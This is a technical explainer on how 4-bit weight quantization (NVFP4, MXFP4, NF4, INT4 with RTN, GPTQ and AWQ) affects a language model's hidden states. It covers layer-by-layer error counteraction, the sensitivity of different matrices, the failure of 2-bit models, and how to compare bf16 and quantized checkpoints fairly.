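# Does 4-bit weight quantization change a language model's internal geometry, and how can it be tested?

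## Four-bit weights, hidden states and what counts as geometry

Quantization means storing a neural network's numbers at lower precision. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers commonly train and release these weights in a 16-bit format such as bfloat16 (bf16), and whoever runs the model for users often rounds them to about 4 bits each. NVIDIA reports in *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* that its own 4-bit format reduces memory use by a factor of about 3.5. The method that takes the least compute is post-training quantization (PTQ), which rounds the weights of a finished model without further training.

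Researchers tend to study the internals of a model in its 16-bit version. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) notes that people build tools for monitoring and steering a model from its full-precision weights, while "4-bit serving is standard". *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) raises a similar concern about features, the internal patterns that researchers match to concepts. The features found in the full-precision model may no longer be the ones that the deployed model uses. It is therefore unclear whether findings about a 16-bit model's internals still hold when the model is served in 4 bits.

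Benchmark scores do not settle whether 4-bit quantization changes a model's internal geometry, because two networks can reach the same answer through different internal states. In February 2026 the software company Red Hat released 4-bit versions of open models with 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. By the company's own measurements, models of 70 to 235 billion parameters kept about 99% of their bf16 accuracy, and models of 7 to 14 billion kept roughly 95 to 98%. That is good evidence that 4-bit serving is practical, but testing for a change in geometry requires directly comparing the internal states of two checkpoints (saved sets of weights). The bf16 checkpoint is the reference, and the quantized checkpoint is the same model with most of its weights rounded.

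### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of *d* numbers for each one, called its embedding vector. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small model that Varshney measured, *d* is 1,536; in Llama-2-7B it is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector separately.

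Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step for layer ℓ as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ),

where h′ₗ is the running sum just after the attention block has added its part. (They leave out the normalization steps, which rescale a vector before each block.) Applying the formula over and over gives the embedding plus everything that every layer so far has added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The hidden state of a token after layer ℓ is the value of the sum at that point. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

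Rounding the weights in the attention and MLP blocks changes what each block adds to the hidden state. An error added in layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a later layer cancels it, and it also alters the input to every layer in between. The hidden error is the quantized model's hidden state minus the bf16 model's for the same token in the same text. It is the total of the errors caused by rounding and by altered inputs.

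Many findings about model internals are claims about directions in the *d*-dimensional space of hidden states. Barez and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis, on which a concept corresponds to a direction φ. The projection of a hidden state onto φ then measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the hidden state pushes the model's output towards the concept. The evidence they review supports a weak version, in which this is true of some concepts but not all. Where the hypothesis holds, a finding depends on the geometry of hidden states, meaning their lengths, their directions and the distances between them.

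The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, "without changing model behavior". This is not true inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately.

### How four bits hold a weight

Four bits can encode only 16 values, and the same 16 values would represent all of a model's weights poorly. Every 4-bit format in common use therefore divides the weights into small groups and stores a 4-bit code for each weight and one scale for each group. To read a weight back, the hardware multiplies its code's value by the group's scale.

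The two newest formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, use the same 4-bit code, called FP4 or E2M1, which has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. It can store the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. Since plus and minus zero are equal, there are 15 distinct values, spaced more closely near zero than at larger magnitudes.

Take a group of weights whose largest magnitude is 0.12, and round one of its members, 0.047, by hand:

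1. The largest weight should land on 6, the largest storable value, so the scale is 0.12 / 6 = 0.02.
2. Dividing the weight by the scale gives 0.047 / 0.02 = 2.35.
3. The nearest storable values are 2 and 3, and 2 is closer.
4. Reading back gives 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

The weight has lost 0.007, or 15% of its size, whereas rounding to bf16 changes a weight by at most about 0.4%. In this group the available magnitudes are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12, so a weight near 0.1 can be off by as much as 0.02, and anything smaller than 0.005 becomes zero. A single large neighbour makes these errors much worse. If the group's largest weight were 1.2, the scale would be 0.2, and 0.047 would become 0.235 before rounding. That is closer to 0 than to 0.5, so the weight would round to zero. This is why groups are kept small.

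NVFP4 uses groups of 16. The scale is an 8-bit floating-point number (FP8, in the variant E4M3, with three fraction bits), so it must be rounded too. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes the procedure. The group scales are first multiplied by a second scale, stored in 32 bits and shared by the whole weight matrix, so that the largest of them fits the FP8 range. Each group scale is then rounded to 8 bits. Suppose the largest weight in the matrix is 0.6. The multiplier is then 6 × 448 / 0.6 = 4,480, where 448 is the largest E4M3 number. The ideal scale of 0.02 becomes 89.6, which rounds to 88, the nearest E4M3 number, so the hardware applies a scale of 88 / 4,480, or about 0.0196. The weight 0.047 still gets the code 2, but it now reads back as 0.0393. The error from rounding the scale is small compared with the error from the code,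 though it affects every weight in the group.

MXFP4 uses groups of 32 weights and allows only powers of two as scales. The *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) gives a basic rule for choosing the scale, which is to take the largest power of two that does not exceed the group's maximum and divide it by 4, the largest power of two in FP4. For a maximum of 0.12, this gives (1/16) / 4 = 1/64. Our weight becomes 3.008, gets the code 3 and reads back as 0.0469, very close to its original value. The largest weight becomes 7.68, which is out of range, so it is clamped to 6 and reads back as 0.094, a loss of 22%. The specification permits other rules. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker AMD, proposes moving up to the next power of two whenever the scaled maximum reaches 7. In our example,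 the scale becomes 1/32 and the largest weight reads back as 0.125.

Two older formats remain in wide use. Grouped INT4 stores evenly spaced integers from −8 to 7 with a scale per group, often of 128 weights. Its asymmetric variant also stores a zero point, which *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026) defines as the integer code that represents zero. The zero point lets the 16 values cover a range that is not centred on zero. NF4, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023 for fine-tuning models with less memory, normally uses groups of 64 weights and spaces its 16 values according to a bell curve, on the grounds that trained weights roughly follow one.

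| Format | Spacing of stored values | Weights per scale | Group scale | Bits per weight | 0.047 reads back as | 0.12 reads back as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | dense near zero | 16 | FP8, plus one 32-bit scale per matrix | 4.5 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| MXFP4 (basic rule) | dense near zero | 32 | power of two | 4.25 | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| NF4 | follows a bell curve | 64 | 32-bit, often compressed further | 4.5, or about 4.13 compressed | 0.053 | 0.120 |
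| Grouped INT4 (symmetric) | even | often 128 | usually 16-bit | about 4.13 | 0.051 | 0.120 |

The bit counts include the group scales. An MXFP4 group takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 per weight, and NVFP4 adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which gives 4.5. The last two columns assume a group maximum of 0.12 and, for NVFP4, a scale of exactly 0.02. NVFP4 is the least accurate on 0.047 only because of where that weight falls between two steps, so these columns do not rank the formats. Over many weights, NVFP4's smaller groups and finer scales tend to make it more accurate, and in NVIDIA's report on pretraining, training was consistently better with NVFP4 than with MXFP4.

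It is less clear which format is better for serving finished models. Frumkin and colleagues compared the two on six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, combining each format with different rounding methods. Neither format was better on every model, and the rounding method affected accuracy as much as the format did. A model can therefore have several different 4-bit versions, and a result about the hidden states of one strictly holds only for that format and rounding method.

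### Which numbers get rounded, and how

Three rounding methods come up often. Round-to-nearest (RTN), the procedure described above, moves each weight to the closest storable value independently of the others. GPTQ rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) finds the input channels that carry the largest values and scales up the weights that multiply them before rounding, so that the most influential weights lose the least precision. It scales the inputs down to compensate.

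GPTQ therefore moves some weights further from their original values than RTN would, to reduce the error in the layer's output. This makes the distance between the original and quantized weights a poor measure of how much the hidden states change.

In their basic form, all three methods quantize only the weights. The activations, which are the numbers a network computes while it runs, including hidden states, stay at 16 bits. Engineers call this W4A16, for 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. They can also round the inputs to each matrix multiplication to 4 bits, which gives W4A4, or A4W4 in the notation of Frumkin and colleagues. This allows faster arithmetic but adds a second source of error, which varies from token to token because each input gets scales that fit its own values. This error can be larger than the error from rounding the weights. When Frumkin and colleagues raised the activations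 from 4 to 6 bits and left the weights at 4, they recovered most of the lost accuracy, and on Llama-3.1-8B the result matched or exceeded their bf16 baseline.

Even a W4A4 model does not normally keep its residual stream in 4 bits. In NVIDIA's pretraining setup, for instance, matrix multiplications take 4-bit inputs but produce bf16 or 32-bit outputs. A researcher who records hidden states from a quantized checkpoint will usually get ordinary 16-bit vectors, whose format does not show that earlier computations used rounded values.

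Four-bit quantization usually leaves some parts of the model unrounded. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) describes a typical weight-only setup, which applies RTN in NVFP4 to the linear weights of every layer but not to the embeddings, the normalization layers or the output matrix. Both checkpoints therefore start each token from the same vector, so the hidden error is zero before the first layer and comes entirely from what the layers add.

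Another family of methods rotates the numbers before rounding them. A few channels of a hidden state often hold very large values, and as with the weight of 1.2 above, one outlier makes the scale too coarse for the rest of its group. A Hadamard rotation spreads each channel's value across many channels. With groups of 16, an outlier of 8 in one channel contributes 8 / √16 = 2 to each of the 16 channels, which is much easier to round. Frumkin and colleagues found that rotation helped MXFP4 considerably but on average made no difference to NVFP4, whose smaller groups already limit how many values an outlier affects.

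*QuaRot* (2024) applies such a rotation to the residual stream, using the freedom that Elhage and colleagues had described. It multiplies the weight matrices by a rotation or its inverse, so that the stream stays rotated throughout the network and each layer undoes the rotation as it takes its input. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) explains why this works despite the normalization steps. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change, and its per-channel multipliers can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Before any rounding, the rotated model therefore computes exactly the same outputs as the original, but almost every hidden state is a different vector, which raises the question of whether the geometry has changed.

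### Three meanings of "the geometry is preserved"

Whether quantization changes a model's geometry depends on what one wants preserved. For a text of *n* tokens, let H be the table of hidden states at one layer, with *n* rows, one per token, and *d* columns. Let H′ be the corresponding table from the quantized checkpoint. People who say that quantization preserves the geometry may mean any of the following.

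- Each token's vector stays put. Every row of H′ is close to the same row of H, so the hidden errors are small.
- The main subspaces stay put. Hidden states do not spread evenly in all *d* directions, and a limited number of directions, which principal component analysis finds, account for most of the variation. On this meaning, the leading directions of H and those of H′ span nearly the same subspace. Principal angles measure how far the two are tilted apart.
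- The shape stays, up to rotation. Some rotation (or reflection) Q carries one cloud of points onto the other, so that H′ ≈ HQ. This amounts to saying that the length of every vector and the distance between every pair of tokens are about the same as before. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the best-known score of this kind, though it also ignores the overall size of the cloud.

Token-by-token agreement is the strictest meaning. If H′ equals H exactly, the subspaces and the shape are also the same, but neither of those implies that H′ equals H. The subspace and shape meanings are also independent of each other, which four points in three dimensions can show. Token A is at (2, 0, 0), B at (−2, 0, 0), C at (0, 1, 0) and D at (0, −1, 0). All four lie in one horizontal plane, which is the main subspace of this cloud.

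| Change | Does each vector stay? | Does the plane stay? | Does the shape stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the cloud by 90° within its plane | no | yes | yes |
| Turn the cloud by 90° around the line through A and B | only A and B | no, one of its two directions is lost | yes |
| Let A and C trade places | only B and D | yes | no, the distance from A to B falls from 4 to about 2.2 |

A measure that compares only subspaces can't detect the trade in the last row, because the plane and the set of points in it stay the same and only the tokens attached to those points change. A shape score compares tokens with one another and ignores the orientation of the cloud as a whole, so it misses the changes in the first two rows.

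With real models, the hidden states agree only approximately. Near-agreement on every token is still the most demanding test, but it does not guarantee good scores on every other measure. For example, if a cloud of hidden states spreads almost equally in two directions, a small error in those states can change which direction has the larger spread. A subspace that keeps one direction and drops the other may then rotate a long way, even though no token has moved far.

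Which meaning of "geometry" matters depends on the finding someone wants to carry over to the quantized model. A probe is a classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether some property is present, in the simplest case by projecting the state onto a fixed direction *w*. A steering vector is a fixed direction added to hidden states to change what the model writes. Both directions are lists of *d* numbers in the coordinates of the bf16 checkpoint, so they carry over only if the hidden states stay where they were, at least along those directions. A finding such as "the model places French and Spanish sentences closer together than French and Chinese ones" requires only that the shape stay the same.

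QuaRot rotates a model's hidden states before rounding. The rotation alone preserves their shape and the model's outputs, but a probe from the original model would give more or less meaningless scores on the rotated states. Anyone who knows the rotation can apply it to the probe vector *w* and recover every score exactly. If the distortion is unknown, the only fix is to fit a new probe on the quantized checkpoint.

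Plain round-to-nearest (RTN) quantization of the weights alone involves no rotation. Both checkpoints start from the same embeddings, and the rounded layers approximate the original ones in the same coordinates. A strict token-by-token comparison of their hidden states is therefore fair, and a change of axes cannot explain a large discrepancy. If a checkpoint has a rotated residual stream, its hidden states need to be rotated back before the comparison. Otherwise, the comparison would show a very large difference even if quantization did hardly any damage.

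## How rounding the weights changes the hidden states

Rounding a weight matrix to NVFP4 changes it by about 9.5%, and a token's hidden state passes through dozens of layers of these rounded matrices. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Yuxiang Chen and colleagues set out to explain why this affects the model's answers so little. They tracked the error in the hidden states from layer to layer, mainly in the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, using the weight-only NVFP4 setup described above.

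Both checkpoints processed the same text from web pages (C4), Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and school maths problems with their solutions (GSM8K). At every position, both predicted the next token from the same preceding text, so their inputs stayed identical even when their predictions differed.

### How errors add up from layer to layer

Let eₗ be the hidden error after layer ℓ, and let δₗ be the quantized model's update in that layer minus the bf16 model's. The error after the layer is therefore the inherited error plus a new one:

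eₗ = eₗ₋₁ + δₗ.

Taking the squared length of both sides gives

‖eₗ‖² = ‖eₗ₋₁‖² + ‖δₗ‖² + 2⟨eₗ₋₁, δₗ⟩.

The last term is twice the inner product of the inherited error and the new error. It is positive when the two errors point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

Suppose the inherited error has length 3 and the new error has length 2. Their sum has length 5 if they point the same way, and √13, or about 3.6, if they are perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3, the squared length is 9 + 4 − 3.6 = 9.4, so the sum has length about 3.07, barely more than the inherited error alone. The effect of direction grows over many layers. Sixty-four errors of length 1 add up to a length of 64 if they all point the same way, but only 8 if each is perpendicular to the sum of those before it.

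The rounded weights stay close to the originals, which is the usual explanation for the success of 4-bit quantization, but it can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues compared a trained model with randomly initialized copies of it, which have the same architecture but no training. In both cases, the cosine between a weight matrix and its NVFP4 version was about 0.996. Yet the final hidden error was 5.5 times as long in the random copies as in the trained model, and 6.7 times as long relative to the hidden state. In four other models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the relative error was 3.7 to 7.9 times larger before training than after it.

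The two networks differ in the inner product between new and inherited errors. These errors were almost exactly perpendicular in the random network, but in the trained network the new errors tended to oppose the inherited ones, with a negative average cosine in 82.5% of the layers. Over the first 48 layers, this opposition, which the paper calls counteraction, cancelled 50.2% of the squared length that the new errors would otherwise have added. Counteraction develops during pretraining. In saved checkpoints of OLMo3-7B and two Pythia models, the cosine starts near zero and is mostly negative by the end.

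The relative error also shrinks when an update makes the hidden state longer, because the same error is then a smaller share of it. On C4, counteraction cancelled 63.4% of the squared relative error that the updates would have added, and the growth of the hidden state cancelled another 18.4%. In the random network, the two effects together cancelled 0.09%.

### Removing the counteraction

To test whether this correlation between the new and inherited errors keeps the total error down, Chen and colleagues changed the direction of the new errors, but not their lengths, in layers 17 to 48 of Qwen3-32B, where counteraction is strongest. When they made each new error perpendicular to the inherited one, the final relative error rose by a factor of 2.94. When they instead flipped the sign of every new error that opposed the inherited one, it rose by a factor of 8.41. The output probabilities also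 moved much further from those of the bf16 model.

Part of the increase was indirect, because without counteraction, later layers produced larger errors of their own. The total that the updates added to the squared relative error grew 4.3-fold. The perpendicular version of the test gave a similar but weaker result on Qwen3-8B, where the squared relative error rose 4.8-fold, or about 2.2-fold in length. No rounding method would produce these altered hidden states, but the test is still good evidence that direction matters, because it changed only the direction of the new errors at each step.

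A layer's new error comes partly from its own rounded weights and partly from its response to the error already in its input. To separate the two, the researchers ran each quantized layer on both the clean and the altered input. The two parts were of similar length, but the direct effect of the rounded weights had no consistent direction relative to the inherited error. The response to the input error accounted for 99.9% of the counteraction. The bf16 version of each layer responded to the altered input in much the same way, so the counteraction is a property of the trained layers, and rounding only supplies the error they respond to.

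*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes a related effect in models without quantization, where a layer's update tends to oppose the update of the layer just before it. Doubling the earlier update in the next layer's input strengthened the opposition, which changed roughly in proportion to the scaling. Chen and colleagues found that the cosine between a hidden state and the next update is positive in about 65% of Qwen3-32B's layers, so updates do not generally oppose the whole hidden state. It is still unclear how far counteraction and the effect between neighbouring layers are the same thing, and why training produces counteraction. One suggestion is that the random noise in training favours networks that tolerate small disturbances.

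Counteraction appears to be common. Chen and colleagues found it in Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models, whether they rounded weights, activations or both, and with RTN, GPTQ and AWQ. But it can't be used on its own to judge which quantized model is better. On Qwen3-4B, the layer-by-layer cosines were almost identical under all three methods, yet the final errors and the changes in output differed, because they also depend on how much error each layer introduces.

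Larger models seem to handle inherited error better. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, studied Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with weights rounded to 3 bits by GPTQ. They approximated the squared relative error R by

Rₗ₊₁ ≈ Gₗ Rₗ + Qₗ,

where Qₗ is the error that layer ℓ introduces and Gₗ is the factor by which it multiplies the error it receives. Inherited error made up most of the total at every depth. In the middle layers, the smaller models kept amplifying it (G above 1), whereas the larger ones passed it on roughly unchanged or shrank it a little. The larger models also introduced less error per layer.

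That analysis was at 3 bits, but the benchmark scores at 4 bits follow the same order. After a correction for guessing, the model with 0.6 billion parameters kept 71% of its original performance, the one with 4 billion kept 95%, and the one with 14 billion kept 98%. A geometric check on a very small model may therefore overstate the damage to a large one.

### Mostly a change of direction

The same hidden error can come from a change in the hidden state's length, a change in its direction, or both. If r is the length of the quantized hidden state divided by that of the original, and α is the angle between them, then

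(relative error)² = (r − 1)² + 2r(1 − cos α).

The first term measures the mismatch in length, and the second measures the change in direction. In Qwen3-32B on C4, the change in direction accounted for 88.9 to 98.7% of the squared relative error, depending on the layer. At the input to the output layer, after the final normalization, the hidden states rotated by an average of about 12.5° over the three datasets, and their length changed by an average of 3.7%.

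If quantization rotates a hidden state by 12.5° without changing its length (r = 1), the squared relative error is 2(1 − cos 12.5°), or about 0.047, and the relative error is about 0.22. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.976, the error is more than a fifth of the original hidden state's length.

The error mostly turns the hidden state rather than changing its length, as nearly any small error unrelated to the hidden state would. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Adding a perpendicular error of length 0.22 to a vector of length 1 turns it by about 12.4° but lengthens it by only 2.4%.

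Rounding the weights can turn each token's hidden-state vector by a different angle and in a different direction. Unlike a rotation shared by all the vectors, this changes the distances between tokens. The length-angle formula treats one token at a time, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

Chen and colleagues give two figures for the relative error after the last layer, which are easy to confuse:

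- The figure of 0.245 is Qwen3-32B's mean over C4, WikiText-103 and GSM8K.
- The figure of about 0.15 has no named dataset. It appears beside the C4 results for Qwen3-32B, and the C4 error totals elsewhere in the paper are compatible with it. But the mean over five models and all three datasets is also 0.148.

Neither should serve as a universal benchmark for 4-bit error, because the error depends heavily on the text. In Qwen3-32B's later layers, it grew much faster on GSM8K's maths text than on C4. The hidden states in those layers were shorter on GSM8K, but the updates were about as long as on C4, so each update and its error made up a larger share of the hidden state. Rescaling the updates in layers 36 to 64 to match the proportions on C4 reduced the final squared relative error on GSM8K from 0.121 to 0.062.

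### Why the output scores move so little

The output layer holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the final hidden state, so it depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle θ between them. The output layer is not rounded here, so a score can change only if the hidden state changes.

A hidden state in Qwen3-32B has 5,120 dimensions. It can turn in any of 5,119 mutually perpendicular directions, and for any given token vector, only one of these leads straight towards it or away from it. If the direction of the turn is random, the angle to a fixed token vector changes on average by the size of the turn times

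√(2 / (π(d − 1))),

which is about 0.011, or one ninetieth, for d = 5,120. A turn of 12.5° should then change the angle to a typical token vector by 0.14°. The measured average was about 0.16°.

The effect on the score also depends on θ. For a hidden state that turns by α without changing length,

relative change in score = (cos α − 1) + tan θ · sin α · q,

where q is a random number whose average size is the same 0.011. The first term is the same for every token. At 12.5° it lowers all scores by 2.4%, which does not affect their order. The second term differs between tokens and grows with tan θ. For a token vector at 70° to the hidden state, it averages about 0.7% of the score, and for one at 88° about 7%. Top-ranked tokens tend to have the smallest angles, so their scores are the most stable in relative terms. In the measurements, errors in both the scores and the log-probabilities did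 increase from the top of the ranking downwards.

Quantization changed the outputs of Qwen3-32B as follows. Cross-entropy is the model's average loss on the text, and KL divergence measures how far the quantized model's probabilities are from the original model's.

| Change after rounding to NVFP4 | C4 | WikiText-103 | GSM8K text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in cross-entropy | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
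| KL divergence | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.079 |
| Positions where the top token changes | 10.7% | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| Share of the top ten tokens that stay in the top ten | 88.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Most of that came from WinoGrande, where it fell by 2.4 points. On each of the other five, accuracy changed by less than half a point, and it rose on two of them.

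The top token can change at about one position in ten, even though top-ranked scores are the most stable, because a change depends on the gap between first and second place. Running text often allows several continuations with nearly equal scores, so a tiny change is enough to reorder them. A multiple-choice benchmark compares only a handful of prepared answers, so most of these swaps don't affect the result. Accuracy loss can therefore be low even when the top token changes often, and neither figure can substitute for the other.

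These results concern single next-token predictions. When a model generates longer text, each flipped token becomes part of the input for later predictions, so the two checkpoints' outputs can diverge further. Chen and colleagues did not trace hidden-state errors through longer generation.

The explanation also assumes that hidden states turn in random directions. The predicted turn of 0.14° is close to the measured 0.16°, which suggests that this is a fair approximation for the average token vector, but it may be a poor one for particular directions. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the 50 main directions of the quantization error in Llama-3.1-8B with those of its original hidden states. At 4 bits the two subspaces overlapped by about 0.3, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The paper describes this error as resembling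 random noise. However, the model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so two random 50-dimensional subspaces would overlap by only about 0.012 (50/4,096), which means the error lies in the model's main directions far more than chance would predict.

### Rare positions with extreme errors

In their error accounting, Chen and colleagues dropped a position if the lengths of the two models' hidden states differed by more than 50% at any layer. This removed 0.28% of positions across all models and datasets, and 0.08% for Qwen3-32B on C4.

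Excluding the extreme positions hardly changes the average error, which is 0.147 without them and 0.148 with them. It changes the measured counteraction much more. Over all models and datasets, counteraction cancels 50.4% of the added squared relative error when these positions are excluded and 30.4% when they are included. At these positions, the quantized model's hidden state moves so far from the original that the layers no longer move it back toward the original. The output also failed in some, but not all, of the cases the researchers examined.

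The effect of quantization also varies among ordinary positions. *SPEAR* (2026), which proposes a correction that adapts to each token, measures the cosine similarity between original and 4-bit models on nine inputs. The mean rose from about 0.85 for a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.92 for a 7-billion one, but the spread between inputs did not shrink. GPTQ and AWQ raised the mean but barely changed the spread. The experiment used one scale per channel, which is coarser than NVFP4's groups of 16, so the exact values don't apply to NVFP4. A mean over tokens should still come with a distribution, or at least with the worst few percent.

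### Which parts of the model are most sensitive

Each layer of a typical model has seven large weight matrices. In the attention block, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens to read from, and the value and output matrices carry information from those tokens to the current one. In the MLP, the gate and up matrices expand the hidden state into a wider vector, and the down matrix reduces it to the original size.

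Cim, Kandemir and Topcu (2026), in *Diagnosing FP4 Inference*, measured how much each type of matrix matters in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their tables show how far perplexity falls when one type of matrix in a fully quantized model is restored to 16 bits in every layer. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a larger fall means that rounding this type did more harm. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are below, with the size of each matrix.

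| Matrix | Weights per layer (millions) | Fall in perplexity, NVFP4 | Fall in perplexity, MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 67.9 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Up | 67.9 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Gate | 67.9 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Attention output | 12.8 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Value | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Key | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Query | 12.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The up and down matrices were the most sensitive in all three models and both formats, and the query and key matrices were usually the least sensitive. Cim and colleagues considered whether outliers explain this, since the inputs to the down matrices contain extreme values, but the up matrices are nearly as sensitive and have much milder inputs.

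Size probably explains a good part of the ranking. An up matrix in this model has 37 times as many weights as a value matrix, yet restoring it helps only about three times as much under NVFP4, so the value matrices are more sensitive per weight. The factual-recall study by Zhou and colleagues is consistent with this. They took facts that Llama-3.1-8B recalled correctly at 16 bits and got wrong at 4, and then quantized one type of matrix at a time. The model still recalled 50% of these facts with only the down matrices at 4 bits, and 54% with only the value matrices, which have a fourteenth as many weights. It recalled 90% with only the query and key matrices at 4 bits.

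The pattern across depth is less stable. In Cim and colleagues' tests, the last layer was often the most sensitive, especially its MLP, but under MXFP4 the first few layers of the smallest model mattered about as much or more. Returning some early layers of the 14-billion-parameter model from MXFP4 to 16 bits made perplexity slightly worse, which can happen when errors in different layers partly cancel. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B lost most of the fragile facts when only the first few layers were at 4 bits, while the losses in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B built up gradually over all layers.

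Developers use such measurements to decide which weights to leave unrounded. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Its NVFP4 release rounds these expert MLPs and keeps the attention blocks, ordinary MLPs, embeddings and output layer in bf16. Rounding the ordinary MLPs too would have saved only 0.5% of the memory, and it raised the KL divergence as much as changing the scaling method in all 49 expert layers did. Two checkpoints labelled NVFP4 can therefore differ in where error first enters their hidden states, so any comparison needs a list of the rounded matrices.

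### Damage at 4 bits and failure at 2 bits

With common post-training methods, a model that works well at 4 bits is usually useless at 2. Zhou and colleagues argue that the 2-bit failure is different in kind, not just in degree. They tested GPTQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B at several precisions on prompts such as "The capital of [X] is". When the 4-bit model gets a fact wrong, the correct answer typically remains among its top few candidates. In the 2-bit model, the correct answer falls to a rank in the thousands, and the model produces common words such as "the" instead.

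The internal measurements differ just as sharply:

- **MLP gates.** A gate's sign largely determines whether a unit in the MLP is active. At 2 bits, more than 30% of the signs flipped. Of the most active 1% of units, few were the same as in the original model. At 4 bits most signs and most of the active units stayed the same.
- **Main directions.** The 50 main directions of the hidden states overlapped with the original ones by more than 0.8 at 4 bits and by almost nothing at 2 bits.
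- **Direction of the error.** The overlap between the main directions of the error and those of the original hidden states, about 0.3 at 4 bits, was about 0.8 at 2 bits. The error falls mostly where the model keeps its strongest signals.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the later layers still work. They copied a hidden state at the last token of the subject's name from the 16-bit model into the quantized one. This raised the probability of the correct answer considerably in the 4-bit model, so its later layers could still use a good input. Copying the state at that token had no effect in the 2-bit model. Quantizing only the first layers to 2 bits was also enough to reduce recall sharply. With the first two layers at 2 bits and the other 30 at 16 bits, the model recalled 42% of the facts that both the 16-bit and 4-bit versions had got right. With the first six at 2 bits, it recalled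 2.5%.

The 4-bit errors were largely repairable without training. Keeping the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B at 8 bits recovered 68% of the facts that the 4-bit model had lost. Similar protection did not repair the 2-bit model, and neither did adding a small correction to each weight matrix.

These results suggest why counteraction might fail at very low precision. Counteraction depends on the quantized layers responding to an inherited error much as the original layers would, and a layer whose gates have flipped computes a different function. This is a conjecture, because Chen and colleagues did not measure counteraction at 2 bits.

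The boundary between the two kinds of failure depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. In the 3-bit comparison by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B kept 38% of its performance with round-to-nearest and 91% with SPQR, a method that stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Even 2-bit weights can be expressive enough in principle. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) proves for a simplified architecture that networks with weights of 2 or more bits can approximate any continuous function, given enough depth. The collapse comes from rounding a model that was trained with much more precise weights.

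## Setting up a fair comparison between the two checkpoints

In Qwen3-32B, rounding the weights to 4 bits moved the final hidden state by roughly 15 to 25% of its length. Mistakes such as giving the two checkpoints different texts or overlooking a rotation of the hidden space can easily produce a larger difference.

### What kind of pair it is

The simplest pair is a released bf16 model and a PTQ version of it. Their weights differ only by the rounding and any adjustments the rounding method made, so quantization is the only change under test. *Qwen3-8B-NVFP4*, a community release, is a good example because its documentation gives the exact revision of Qwen3-8B that was quantized. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, and comparing against a different revision would add differences unrelated to quantization.

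Some quantized checkpoints are trained further after rounding. NVIDIA (2026) made the 4-bit version of its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model by quantization-aware distillation (QAD), which rounds the bf16 model and then trains the rounded copy to reproduce the original's output probabilities. The bf16 model is still the natural reference, but differences from it can come from either the rounding or the training, and the training objective does not include hidden states. Separating the two effects requires a third checkpoint, the PTQ version from which the distillation started.

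Models trained in 4 bits are harder to compare fairly, because an independent bf16 original may not exist. Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training*, from November 2026, describes Inkling 2 Small, whose expert layers used NVFP4 in every forward pass from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation, the company rounded the expert weights, over 90% of all parameters, to MXFP4 only during post-training.

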